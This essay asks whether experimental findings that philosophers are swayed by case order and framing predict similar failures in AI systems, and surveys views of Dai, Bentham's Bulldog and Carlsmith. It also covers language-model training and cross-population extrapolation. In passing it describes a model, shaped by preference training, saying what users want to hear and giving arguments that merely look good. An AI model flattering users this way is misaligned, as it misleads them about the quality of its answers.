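# Why human failures in philosophy may not predict failures in AI systems

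## The argument from human philosophers to AI

Philosophical competence is skill at reaching well-supported answers to questions that have no agreed method and no answer key, such as whether an act is wrong, what knowledge is, or how a rational person should choose under uncertainty. Many very intelligent and well-trained people seem to have less of it than their other abilities would suggest. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) infer that very capable AI systems may lack it too. They care because they expect societies to rely on such systems for philosophical questions such as what people owe to artificial minds or how to govern the settlement of space, where a wrong answer might last.

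The inference runs like this:

1. Many highly intelligent, well-trained people do philosophy badly.
2. If general reasoning ability were enough for philosophical competence, these people would do it well. So general reasoning ability does not by itself bring philosophical competence.
3. General reasoning ability is what people mostly have in mind when they call an AI system very capable.
4. So a very capable AI system may lack philosophical competence.

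The conclusion says only "may", and hardly anyone denies that. Changing "may" to "probably will" is disputed, and whether the change is justified depends on why the people in step 1 fail. Perhaps philosophy requires something besides reasoning ability, in which case an AI system with more reasoning ability and nothing else would also fail. Or perhaps reasoning ability is enough, but people are hindered by obstacles such as a career that rewards cleverness over being right, a wish to believe, or a short memory. An AI system without those obstacles might then succeed. Step 2 is true in both cases. A finding about people *carries over* when it justifies expecting the same failure in an AI system, so whether the findings about bad philosophy carry over depends on what causes it.

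The people in step 1 also all fall within the human range of ability, but the conclusion is about AI systems that may end up well outside it.

### Bad philosophers as supervisors

Wei Dai, a computer engineer and long-standing writer on AI safety, states the premise that people do a lot of bad philosophy and often cannot recognise good philosophy. His example is the popularity of "two-boxing" among professional philosophers. In Newcomb's problem, a very reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would take that box alone. A second, open box holds a small sum, and you may take just the closed box or both. Two-boxers take both, arguing that the prediction has already been made, so taking the open box as well can only add money. Dai thinks this is a mistake. The example is weaker evidence than he suggests, because two-boxing has able defenders, and only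 readers who already disagree with them will count its popularity as a failure.

The argument depends more on the second half of the premise. Dai asks how users or developers would know how to get good philosophy out of an AI system that had learned to do it, and which philosophers they would tell it to emulate. Later training might even remove the skill if it rewards arguments for looking good to the user. In this version of the argument, the supervisors are the ones who fail, so proving that AI systems are free of every human bias would not refute it.

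Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, compared AI philosophy to the image generators of the time, which drew convincing landscapes but gave people six fingers. He attributed the bad hands to training data that contained too few good pictures of hands. Developers could fix this because anyone can spot a bad hand and it is easy to photograph more good ones. Good examples of philosophy are also scarce, but nobody can produce more of them quickly, and it is hard to tell whether an attempt has succeeded. Image generators have since become much better at hands, as Dai noted in a later comment. This fits his account of why hands were fixable, but it does not test his claims about philosophy.

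A commenter on the same post asked why AI would not become competent at philosophy by default, by learning from the existing literature and human ratings of its answers. The commenter argued that people would surely notice an incompetent AI philosopher, just as they would not employ an AI mathematician that was bad at mathematics. Dai answered that he was uncertain about much of this and that the uncertainty leaves a lot of room for risk. The comparison with mathematics assumes that people can tell good philosophy from bad. Dai doubts this, but his answer, though fair, did not show that they can't. He was still discussing the worry in June 2026, when his Forethought interview, *Could AI help solve philosophy?*, covered whether the wisdom of leading AI systems must lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

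### The case for expecting competence

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog and was a visiting scholar at the research organisation Forethought, draws a more hopeful conclusion from the human record. In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), he argued that human intuitions often go wrong because of biases. For example, he said, people neglect the scale of a problem because they cannot picture it. He wrote that a superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than any human) presumably "wouldn't display biases of the standard sorts".

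He offers no experimental evidence for that claim, and he qualifies it with "in the limit", so it doesn't cover systems built before that limit is reached. It also covers only the standard biases, and a system free of those could still make errors of its own.

His other argument is better, because it uses the same human evidence to support the opposite conclusion. People do know some philosophy. He thinks philosophers now know that logical positivism (roughly, the doctrine that only verifiable statements have factual meaning) is false, and that average utilitarianism (the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average welfare) is the wrong moral theory. Evolution selected for reproduction rather than for knowing such things, but it made people clever along the way, and philosophical ability was a by-product. If a process that didn't select for philosophy produced a fair amount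 of competence in it, then developers who want clear thinking from their systems should be able to produce more. He also compares philosophy with biology, where a certain level of skill lets a person see that the theory of evolution is true. Presumably some level of philosophical skill does the same for certain moral theories.

Bentham's Bulldog puts the odds that the world could in principle build AI systems that discover the right answers to important moral questions at about 60 per cent, and thinks that systems that miss the right answers would still probably come closer to them than people do. He ranks current models below doctoral students in philosophy and above most undergraduates. He is unsure whether general superintelligence brings philosophical ability with it. Careful reflection might only make beliefs consistent with one another, in which case a system with wrong starting points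 would reach consistent but wrong conclusions. Removing bias would not fix this problem, which is close to Dai's worry.

### Capability and disposition

Joe Carlsmith's January 2026 essay *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* divides philosophical competence into capability and disposition, whereas both sides so far have treated it as one thing that a system has or lacks. (Carlsmith works at Anthropic, an AI developer, but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) Capability means being good at the sort of philosophy that humans would endorse on reflection, and disposition means actually doing it. He thinks that capability will probably arrive by default, eventually, and that disposition is the main challenge.

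Manipulation is his central example. A highly capable system will constantly have to decide which ways of influencing people are acceptable, often in situations unlike anything in human experience and sometimes too complicated to explain to a human. It may be able to work out exactly how people would extend their ethics to these situations, but that doesn't guarantee it will act on that knowledge.

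Carlsmith expects AI to gain the capability because a system that is better than humans across the board will, by hypothesis, be better at this too. That is true by definition, so it cannot rule out a system that is better than humans at nearly everything but worse at philosophy. Dai asked about such a system in a comment on *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* on 30 January 2026. He wrote that if AI overtakes people in most fields while its philosophy lags or comes out distorted, it would seem too late to stop. He added that a system might look philosophically competent without having learned all the important parts of what human philosophers do. Carlsmith partly agrees, granting that people may need the capability early and that developers might have to make a special effort to get it by then.

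The distinction also applies to people, which weakens step 2. A philosopher might take other people's theories apart with great skill but go easy on her own. She has the capability, but something about her situation or motives keeps her from using it when doing so would hurt her. If most bad philosophy by clever people is like this, step 1 gives little reason to think that reasoning ability isn't enough for philosophical competence, but good reason to ask what an AI system's training rewards.

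### What counts as failure without an answer key

Most philosophical questions have no agreed answers, but a critic can still recognize some signs that someone does philosophy badly without knowing who is right.

One sign is a judgment that moves with something irrelevant. An *order effect* is a change in judgment caused only by the order in which someone sees the cases. A *framing effect* is a change in judgment caused only by how someone words the same facts. *Omission bias* is a preference for inaction that persists even when the framing reverses which outcome inaction brings. Suppose a person approves of diverting a runaway trolley when that case comes first and condemns it when the case comes after a more disturbing one. An observer can have no view at all about trolleys and still conclude that the order of the questions is doing some of the work that reasons ought to do. (Experiments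 of this kind on professional philosophers supply much of the evidence for step 1.)

Inconsistency by a person's own standards is another sign of failure. Much philosophy consists of adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium. Someone who asserts a principle, rejects what plainly follows from it and changes neither has failed by her own method. Passing this test shows less than failing it, because a consistent set of beliefs can be entirely false.

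Overconfidence is easier to detect in a group than in an individual. Suppose experts split evenly over a yes-or-no question and each is 90 per cent sure of their own answer. Half of them must be wrong, so their average confidence is 90 per cent but their accuracy is 50 per cent. Dai makes the complaint informally, crediting analytic philosophy, the dominant style in English-speaking universities, with asking important questions and setting out plausible answers, but faulting individual philosophers for being too sure of their own answers.

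The arithmetic requires lasting disagreement among experts, and Dai also treats such disagreement as a sign of failure in its own right. In his reply to Carlsmith, he argued that much of human philosophy must be wrong, given how much people disagree even within the analytic tradition, let alone across all the traditions on Earth. This inference holds only where a question has a single right answer. Carlsmith suspects that in ethics, and perhaps in some other areas, there may be no objectively correct way to proceed, so there may be no fact that makes one side of a disagreement wrong. That is why he speaks of "human-like" philosophy rather than correct philosophy. Disagreement is therefore the least reliable of these signs. The most reliable is a shift in judgment caused only by word order or sequence, because it counts as a defect on nearly any view of what philosophy is for.

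### How developers make a language model

Whether a human cause of failure has a counterpart in an AI system depends on how the system was developed. Today's AI assistants are built on *language models*, AI systems trained to continue text.

The first training stage is *pretraining*. Developers take a very large amount of mostly human text and cut it into short pieces called tokens. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, it lowers the average of −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), where xₜ is the actual next token and x₁, …, xₜ₋₁ are the tokens before it. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, a guest in Limitless' *Dwarkesh Patel*, said that models trained on trillions of tokens of human thought are "fitting the mold of human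 thought". The formula does not measure whether the text is true, so the model is trained to predict fallacies that people often commit in print just as it is trained to predict other patterns.

The result is a *base model*. It may continue a question with three more questions, as an exam paper would, so developers next train it on example conversations in which an assistant gives helpful answers. They then use *preference training*, in which human or AI raters compare answers and the model becomes more likely to give the kinds they prefer. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

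In *training on checkable answers*, a program or an answer key determines the reward, rather than a person's preference. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, the program checks the result, and attempts that pass become more likely. Patel described training on mathematics and coding puzzles as the newer way of giving models reasoning abilities. This training goes together with reasoning at length, in which the model writes out many steps before its final answer, so that later steps can build on earlier ones or correct them. Developers combine and order these later stages in different ways.

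Most philosophical questions lack checkable answers, so a model's answers to them come from human text, raters' preferences, and whatever habits carry over from mathematics and code. How much carries over is an open question.

### Differences that cut both ways

A system made like this differs from a human philosopher in many ways. Some of these differences are reasons to set the human evidence aside. For example, a language model does not get tired or worry about tenure. But a difference can also mean that the AI system lacks something that makes people tolerably good at philosophy.

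Bentham's Bulldog considers an objection to his own view, that a system that cannot feel pleasure or pain might be unable to see why pleasure is worth having and pain worth avoiding. He replies that models trained on human data will probably pick up many human intuitions, and that current ones already agree that pointless intense pain is bad. He adds that if consciousness turns out to be necessary, people should build conscious AI systems for this work. The first reply is only partly reassuring. A model could agree that pain is bad because that view is nearly universal in its training text, and such agreement would give little guidance on a strange case that no one has written about.

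People dispute how deep the differences between human and AI thinking go. In the comments on Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy* (2026), a reader objected to the claim that human experts think differently from language models and better than they do. The reader suggested that human brains may also unconsciously predict what comes next. The reader meant this as a defence of the models, but if the likeness is real, it also strengthens the inference from human failure to AI failure, because systems that work alike share more ways of failing.

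## What studies of philosophers and of intelligent people found

Most of the experimental evidence that well-trained people do philosophy badly comes from studies that compare professional philosophers with people who never studied philosophy. Researchers give both groups short moral stories, vary a detail that should make no difference, and measure how much the answers change. If philosophical training made judgment more reliable, the philosophers' answers should change less.

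### The order of the cases

In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) used this method on professional philosophers, academics from other fields, and people outside universities. The philosophers had graduate degrees in philosophy, and most came from ranked doctoral departments.

Some of the stories were versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a runaway boxcar will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it will kill one. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person into the boxcar's path. Participants saw both stories and rated each act on a seven-point scale from extremely morally good to extremely morally bad. The table gives the percentage of each group who rated the two acts the same.

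| Group | Switch shown first | Push shown first |
|---|---|---|
| People outside universities | 53% | 68% |
| Academics in other fields | 55% | 71% |
| Professional philosophers | 54% | 73% |
| Philosophers with a doctorate and a background in ethics | 50% | 75% |

The order affected every group, and philosophers at least as much as anyone else. The 91 ethicists in the last row had the largest gap, but the differences between groups are small enough to be due to chance.

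The shift is mainly in judgments of Switch. People who see Push first condemn it, then tend to condemn Switch too because it looks similar. People who see Switch first tend to approve of it, but they still condemn Push and accept that they have rated the two differently. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposed, as a general rule, that order changes people's judgment of an act only when they normally find that act acceptable and it comes immediately after one they find unacceptable.

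Schwitzgebel and Cushman also found that the order of the stories affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's in two other kinds of story. One kind tested moral luck by comparing a drunk driver who hits a tree with one who, by bad luck, hits a girl. The other compared acts with omissions, such as snatching a life vest from a drowning person and failing to offer him one.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood objected in *Synthese* that such a shift need not be irrational, because someone may learn something from the first case that bears on the second. They added that order also affects perception, yet people don't stop trusting their eyes because of it. Schwitzgebel accepted the point about perception but replied that what matters is how large and how common the effects are. In his studies, order shifted opinion by roughly 10 to 20 per cent. He also thought that experts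 were unlikely to learn anything new about trolley cases during a short questionnaire. That seems right for philosophers who already know the cases, as most do.

### From cases to principles

Many philosophers explain the difference between Push and Switch with the Doctrine of the Double Effect. It holds that harming someone as a means to a good outcome is worse than causing the same harm as a foreseen side effect. In Push, the heavy person's body stops the boxcar, whereas in Switch the rescue would work just as well if the sidetrack were empty.

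At the end of the 2012 questionnaire, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether using one person's death as a means to saving several is morally better than, worse than or the same as causing that death as a side effect. Schwitzgebel reported in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012) that 62 per cent of the philosophers who had seen Switch first endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen Push first.

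The gap widened when the experimenters also varied the order of a moral-luck pair. Seventy per cent of philosophers endorsed the doctrine when both pairs were in the order that encourages people to rate the cases differently, compared with 28 per cent when both were in the opposite order. Among philosophers with doctorates and a background in ethics, the figures were 62 and 29 per cent. Horne and Livengood's objection about learning is much weaker here, because all the philosophers had read the same stories by this point.

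Schwitzgebel concluded that philosophical skill in such cases is largely skill at choosing principles to justify judgments already made for other reasons. A commenter replied that he was treating the proper method of ethics as a fallacy, since moral philosophers are supposed to look for principles that fit their judgments about cases. Schwitzgebel answered that a philosopher might reach a true principle this way, but if her judgments depend heavily on something she would never accept as a reason, the principle she builds on them does too.

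This finding, which would be the most damaging one about philosophers if it were secure, did not replicate. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, recruited a new sample of 497 philosophers, 94 per cent of them with doctorates, and 921 academics from other fields. This time 59 per cent of the philosophers endorsed the doctrine after seeing Switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second. The difference is well within what chance would produce and is in the opposite direction to the original effect.

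The second questionnaire left out the first one's moral-luck stories and added other stories, and half of the participants were instructed to reflect. Only 66 philosophers unfamiliar with the previous research took a version close to the original, too few to show whether the earlier effect persisted.

The swing from 70 to 28 per cent is too uncertain to rely on, but there was some other evidence that cases influence principles. Instead of Push, some participants read Drop, a story in which someone pulls a lever to drop a person into the boxcar's path. Philosophers who read Drop later answered differently from those who read Push when asked whether harming someone face to face is better or worse than harming them less directly. So the cases a philosopher has just read probably affect the principles she accepts, at least sometimes.

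### Reflection, familiarity and the disease problem

The effect of order on the cases themselves did replicate in 2015. Of all participants, 24 per cent rated Push and Switch the same when Switch came first, compared with 45 per cent when Switch came second. With Drop in place of Push, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. On the seven-point scale, where higher means morally worse, the average rating of Switch rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when another case preceded it. The average for Push also changed, but only from 5.5 to 5.2, so the rule that order changes judgments only of normally acceptable acts is slightly too strict.

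Schwitzgebel and Cushman designed this study to find conditions in which philosophers would do better. They told half the participants to think about arguments on both sides and other ways of describing each case, and made them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. The instructions had some effect, since median response times for the two trolley cases roughly doubled, from 49 and 34 seconds to 98 and 66. Reflection also made people less likely to rate the two acts the same, but it did not detectably reduce the influence of order for philosophers or anyone else.

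The study also tested framing, with a problem that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous. Some participants read that a disease will kill 800 people unless someone acts. Program A saves 200 of them. Program B has a one-in-four chance of saving all 800 and a three-in-four chance of saving nobody, so both programs save 200 people on average. Other participants read the same choice described by the number who will die, with 600 people dying under Program A.

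When the options were worded in terms of people dying, 79 per cent of philosophers chose the gamble, compared with 32 per cent when they were worded in terms of people being saved. Among the other academics, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. These figures combine the disease story with a similar one about a nuclear accident, and count only the first such story each person saw. The philosophers' gap of 47 percentage points is very large for a change of wording, and it was no smaller than the other academics' gap.

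David Mandel, a psychologist, has argued that people may be answering sensibly. If they read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "600 will die" as "at least 600", then the sure option is better in the first wording than in the second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman replied that experts should know the numbers are meant to be exact, so the wording should affect their answers less. Each participant also saw a second problem with the opposite wording, and answers to it moved towards those given to the first. Mandel's reading doesn't predict this shift, because the wording means the same thing whether it comes first or second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman left open the possibility that some other reading might make the answers rational.

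Expertise on these particular problems did not help either. Of the philosophers, 77 per cent said they already knew both trolley problems and the Doctrine of the Double Effect, 40 per cent said they had held a stable opinion about them, and 20 per cent claimed expertise. None of these groups showed smaller order effects than the remaining philosophers. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent rated the trolley cases the same when Switch came first and 56 per cent when it came second. Among the rest, the figures were 42 and 52 per cent. This does not show that ethicists are worse, since the comparison included only 99 of them and was one of many.

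Schwitzgebel and Cushman were surprised by their results. They still expected that someone like Judith Jarvis Thomson, who wrote some of the best-known papers on the trolley problem, would not be much swayed by the order of the cases, and they may be right about a few specialists. The comparison group also limits what the study can show about ability in general, because almost everyone in it had a doctorate, and comparing similar groups understates the effect of ability.

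### Points of view and personality

Two smaller lines of research claimed to find other irrelevant influences on philosophers, but neither is as strong as the work on order and framing.

Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, tested whether people judge a story differently when it is about "you" rather than someone else. In one story, a captain is about to execute twenty prisoners but offers to spare nineteen if a visitor shoots one himself. Among 40 undergraduates, 19 per cent thought they would be morally obligated to shoot, but 53 per cent thought a visitor called Jim would be. Among 62 philosophers, the difference was reversed: 36 per cent thought they themselves would be obligated, and 9 per cent thought Jim would be.

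Tobia and colleagues found the same reversal for permissibility in the Switch case. Among 49 philosophers, 89 per cent of those who imagined themselves at the switch thought it permissible to throw it, compared with 64 per cent of those who read about John. In an earlier experiment by other researchers, undergraduates had been more lenient towards John than towards themselves. Tobia and colleagues considered whether the philosophers had a good reason for the difference, such as a belief that their own motives were better than an ordinary person's. They replied that anyone defending the philosophers in this way would have to show both that many philosophers hold this belief and that it is true.

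The samples were small, however, and a larger experiment by Joachim Horvath and Alex Wiegmann later found no such difference in philosophers or laypeople. They judged that the effect probably wasn't real and pointed to another failed replication. The original finding is therefore weak evidence against philosophers.

The other line of research concerns personality. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) asked German participants whether a person in a fully determined world could act freely and be morally responsible. Compatibilism is the view that free will can exist in such a world. The participants also filled in a questionnaire measuring extraversion and took a test of ten true-or-false statements about the free-will literature, with a point deducted for each wrong answer to discourage guessing.

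People who knew more about the subject leaned against compatibilism. But among people with equal knowledge, those who scored higher on warmth, one component of extraversion, leaned towards it. Warmth accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers, roughly the same as in the general public. This is a correlation of about 0.2, which is too weak to reliably predict any one person's view. The knowledge test was hard, and the 44 philosophy graduate students who took it to check its reliability averaged 2.9 points.

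A correlation with personality is weaker evidence of a cause than an order effect is. If reversing two stories changes what people think about them, that shows the order was the cause. But researchers didn't assign these participants their personalities, so something else might explain why warm people tend to be compatibilists. Byrd (2022), in *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike*, found similar correlations in two studies with 1,299 participants, both laypeople and philosophers. For example, people who did better on tests of reflective thinking were more likely to prefer atheism to theism. That might be a bias, or reflection might lead people to a better-supported view, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

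### The expertise defence

Before anyone tested philosophers, defenders of philosophical method answered experiments on ordinary people with the expertise defence. It holds that training makes philosophers' intuitions more reliable, perhaps by teaching them to notice ambiguities or to see which details of a case matter. On this view, we shouldn't distrust philosophers because undergraduates judge trolley problems inconsistently, just as we don't distrust mathematicians because the public has poor intuitions about infinity.

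*An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise* reported a survey of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, the vast majority of whom believed that moral expertise exists and that philosophical training contributes to it. Their belief is weak evidence for either claim, since philosophers have an obvious interest in both being true.

There is better evidence that philosophers reason well in some respects. Livengood and colleagues (2010), in *Philosophical temperament*, gave people a few simple mathematics problems in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong, and philosophers did better than others with similar education. Philosophers may have learned to be reflective, or reflective people may choose philosophy. Deanna Kuhn (1991), in *The Skills of Argument*, found philosophy graduate students much better than schoolteachers and others at evaluating arguments and evidence, though she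 tested only five of the students. Neither result shows whether philosophers' judgments about moral cases are more reliable, since a person can be excellent at criticising arguments and still start from a premise that seemed right to her only because of the story she read before it.

In *How not to test for philosophical expertise*, Regina Rini tried to save the defence by arguing that the experiments used cases too well known for a fair comparison. An undergraduate reading about a trolley has to work out an answer, but a philosopher who has read and taught the case for years should be able to remember what she thinks. The order of the questions can't change a judgement she has already made. If philosophers' answers still change with the order, perhaps they never formed an opinion on these cases, or know that their opinions are unsettled and don't rely on them in their work.

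She also distinguished having better intuitions from making better use of them. Philosophers might have the same unreliable first reactions as everyone else but be good at discarding the bad ones before building a theory. An experiment that collects only first reactions would miss this skill.

The 2015 study partly addresses this. Participants who said they had held a stable opinion shifted their judgments as much as those who said they had not. If philosophers can't tell which of their own intuitions are stable, it is hard to see how they could discard the unstable ones. Rini replied that people may be reluctant to call their professional opinions unstable, and may understand the word differently than she does. She wanted tests on philosophers who rely on a particular intuition in their published work. Such tests would be more convincing, but until someone runs them, the defence has little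 direct support on this point.

The best evidence in its favour comes from the larger experiment already mentioned, which Horvath and Wiegmann summarised for a philosophy blog in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. They tested moral philosophers and laypeople on five framing effects adapted to moral stories, and fixed their analysis in advance. In one story, a man on a pier can make a noise to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Participants read either that making the noise would result in the five being saved or that it would result in the fisherman being killed, and then rated whether the man should do it.

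This wording had a statistically significant effect on laypeople but not on philosophers. Wording of the disease type had a significant effect on philosophers too, and it was the largest of the five effects. With all five stories combined, framing affected both groups. The average shift was smaller in philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The result for the shark story is weaker than it sounds. An effect can be statistically significant in one group but not in another even when the two groups hardly differ. A reader asked whether the philosophers' advantage would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests. One author replied that it would not for the shark story, but that he would bet on it replicating.

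Horvath and Wiegmann think their findings leave room for at most a limited version of the expertise defence, in which philosophers resist some influences on their judgment better than laypeople do, but not others. Philosophers can't tell by reflection alone which influences they resist better. Chess players learn where their intuitions fail by losing games, but philosophers seldom get such feedback.

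### Intelligence and bias outside philosophy

Philosophers differ from other people in both training and ability, so experiments on them can't separate the effects of the two. Psychologists have studied ability more directly by comparing people's biases with their scores on tests of cognitive ability.

People who score higher on tests of cognitive ability tend to give better answers on many of the standard tasks used to study bias, such as choosing between gambles. But two of the exceptions matter a good deal for philosophy.

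The bias blind spot is people's tendency to think that biases affect others more than themselves. West, Meserve and Stanovich (2012), in *Cognitive Sophistication Does Not Attenuate the Bias Blind Spot*, described several well-known biases to students and asked them how prone they and other people were to each. The students thought others were more prone. The blind spot was no smaller in students with higher cognitive ability, and if anything slightly larger.

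West and colleagues checked the students' performance on the tasks and found that those without the blind spot were no better at avoiding the biases themselves. This counts against the possibility that the abler students were right about their own objectivity, though ability does help with some biases. A person's opinion of her own objectivity is therefore a poor guide to it. The philosophers who reported stable opinions, but whose answers shifted anyway, fit this pattern.

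The other exception is myside bias, the tendency to search for and evaluate evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In one experiment by Keith Stanovich and Richard West, American students were more willing to ban a dangerous German car from American roads than to say that Germany should ban an equally dangerous American car. Students with higher university entrance test scores favoured their own side about as much as the others did. *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (Stanovich, West and Toplak, 2013) reviewed this and other kinds of experiments and concluded that the size of the bias has very little relation to intelligence.

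Much of philosophy consists of evaluating arguments for and against a view one already holds. If cognitive ability doesn't reduce myside bias, more intelligent philosophers may argue better without being more willing to change their minds. But most of this research used university students, so it provides little evidence about abilities far above theirs.

### Newcomb's problem and expert disagreement

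All these experiments look for judgments that change when they shouldn't. Lasting disagreement is a different kind of evidence. Newcomb's problem, which Dai used as an example of philosophers going wrong, is a good test of how much we can infer from such disagreement.

Suppose the open box holds $1,000, and the closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take it alone and nothing otherwise. Let p be the probability that the predictor is right about you. The argument for taking one box treats your choice as evidence of what the predictor did:

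- taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000 on average;
- taking both is worth (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 on average.

Taking one box has the higher expected value whenever p is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. With p at 0.99, the expected value is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both.

Two-boxers treat the contents of the closed box as already fixed. If q is the probability that the box holds $1,000,000, taking only that box is worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000 whatever q is.

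In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, David Bourget and David Chalmers asked professional philosophers about Newcomb's problem. About 39 per cent favoured taking both boxes and about 31 per cent favoured taking only one. The rest were undecided or gave another answer.

If the problem has a single right answer, at least 31 per cent of these philosophers have it wrong. But we can't tell from the survey whether the 31 per cent or the 39 per cent are mistaken. Neither group is a majority, and even a majority could be wrong.

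Both calculations are correct, so the split also doesn't show that either side has reasoned carelessly. The two sides disagree about whether a rational person should act on the calculation that treats a choice as evidence about the world or the one that counts only what the choice causes. Some philosophers might even say that "rational" has two meanings here and that each side is right about one of them.

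## When a finding about people supports a prediction about AI

Using the experiments on philosophers to make predictions about AI systems means applying a finding about one population to another, as medical researchers have long had to do. Aflatoxins, poisons that some moulds produce, cause cancer in rats, but researchers found no such effect in mice. No one can ethically feed aflatoxins to people to find out whether they respond like rats or like mice, and people seem about as different from one as from the other.

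### Comparing causes

The philosopher Daniel Steel uses aflatoxins as his main example in *Across the Boundaries*, a book about such inferences. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott reviewed the book with research on language models in mind. The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a finding holds in the new population unless there is a known reason to think otherwise. But someone who knows little about the two populations also knows of few differences between them, so ignorance makes the inference easier to justify. One example of simple induction is the argument that AI systems will do philosophy badly because they are intelligent and intelligent people do it badly.

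Steel prefers to break the process into stages and compare the stages where a difference would matter most. For example, the body processes aflatoxins in two phases. The first works similarly in mice, rats and people. In the second, mice detoxify the poison much more effectively than rats or people do. Rats are therefore the better guide to people, and researchers could establish this without tracing the whole path from poison to tumour in people.

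Two systems can also do the same job by different means, a point the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks stressed in their work on animal experiments. Pigs and people both get rid of phenol, a toxic compound, by making it easier to dissolve in water, but pigs do this almost entirely with one chemical reaction and people mainly with another. LaFollette and Shanks concluded that animals are good sources of hypotheses about people but usually poor stand-ins for people when testing those hypotheses, because a test requires the causes to match. *Evaluating animal models*, a later paper, calls their classification of animal models flawed but grants that their concern about extrapolation still holds. That concern applies to AI too. A language model's essay on the trolley problem may read like a philosopher's. This resemblance is a good reason to check whether the model makes the philosopher's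 mistakes, but it doesn't show that the model will.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, put the point mathematically. Suppose researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older. If people of the same age respond in the same way in both cities, the researchers can use this formula:

P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z), summed over the age groups z

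The left side is the probability of outcome y in New York if everyone there gets treatment x. On the right, the first term comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second is each age group's share of New York's population. In an invented example, the treatment works for 60 per cent of younger people and 20 per cent of older people. If half the people in Los Angeles are young, it works for 40 per cent of people there. If a quarter of the people in New York are young, it should work for 30 per cent there.

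Suppose the researchers recorded language skill instead of age, and skill differs between the cities. The Los Angeles result needs adjustment if the difference in skill reflects a difference in age, but not if New Yorkers simply acquire language skills at a younger age. The data could look the same either way, so the researchers can't tell whether to adjust the result without knowing why the cities differ. Pearl and Bareinboim call the problem "a causal, not statistical notion".

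To judge whether a finding about one population applies to another, researchers draw diagrams of causes and mark every place where the two populations might work differently. Leaving a place unmarked assumes that the mechanism is the same in both, and if every place is marked, nothing carries over. A diagram for people and language models would have many marks. It might even be impossible to draw, because the method assumes that both populations share a basic diagram, and a language model has no career or childhood to put in it. So nobody can calculate an AI system's philosophical errors from a philosopher's. But anyone who predicts those errors from human evidence should be able to name a mechanism they think is the same in both.

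Extrapolation faces a problem that Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. Researchers must already know a good deal about the target to know that it has the same mechanism, and if they know enough, they no longer need the extrapolation. AI researchers can partly avoid this problem by giving a current model the trolley stories in both orders and comparing its answers. For that purpose, the human results are only a source of ideas. Extrapolation matters for systems that don't exist yet and for philosophical questions on which nobody can score the answers.

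Results on current models are more relevant than results on people, but predicting future systems from them is still extrapolation, and developers keep changing the systems. Steel describes an irrigation project in a Malaysian village that allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. At first everyone benefited. But the second crop required a quick harvest, so landowners rented combine harvesters and hired fewer labourers, and poorer villagers lost wages. An observer who had understood the village's economy perfectly before the project might still have mispredicted the project's effects. Similarly, a developer who trains a known bias out of a model may change other things about how it reaches its answers.

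### Four possible results

A comparison of causes can come out in four ways.

| Case | What happens in the AI system | What the human finding supports |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cause | The cause that makes people fail is present too | Expecting the same failure, unless something counteracts it |
| Absent cause | The human cause is missing and nothing replaces it | No prediction of failure |
| Substitute cause | A different cause produces the same failure | Looking for the failure, but not yet expecting it |
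| Machine-only error | The system makes an error that people don't make | Nothing either way |

Lack of feedback is a plausible shared cause, since neither a philosopher nor a model usually finds out whether an answer about free will was right. Tiredness is a plausible absent cause, since models probably don't get tired. A philosopher may say what her colleagues want to hear because she needs a job, and a model may say what its user wants to hear because raters preferred such answers during training. The raters' preference would then be a substitute cause. The clearest examples of machine-only errors come from image recognition. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes a photograph that a program first classified as an orange, then as a power drill after someone changed it slightly.

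Strictly speaking, a finding about people supports a prediction about AI only when the same cause produces the failure in both. If a different cause produces it in the model, someone who predicted the failure from human evidence would be right by luck. The remedies would also differ. Secure jobs, for example, might make philosophers more candid but would do nothing for a model. The effect might also be much larger or smaller in the model than in people.

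Even if an AI system shares the cause of a human failure, it may not fail in the same way. LaFollette and Shanks pointed out that mechanisms shared by two species can produce different results if they interact with mechanisms the species don't share. For example, a person and a model might both get little feedback, but the model might have another way to catch its mistakes.

Whether people and AI systems share a cause of failure can also depend on how the cause is described. Language models don't fear unemployment as philosophers might, but both may be under pressure to please whoever evaluates their answers. The better description is of whatever would have to change for the failure to stop. If philosophers with secure jobs still flattered their reviewers, "fear of unemployment" would be the wrong description, and the absence of that fear in AI systems would not be very reassuring.

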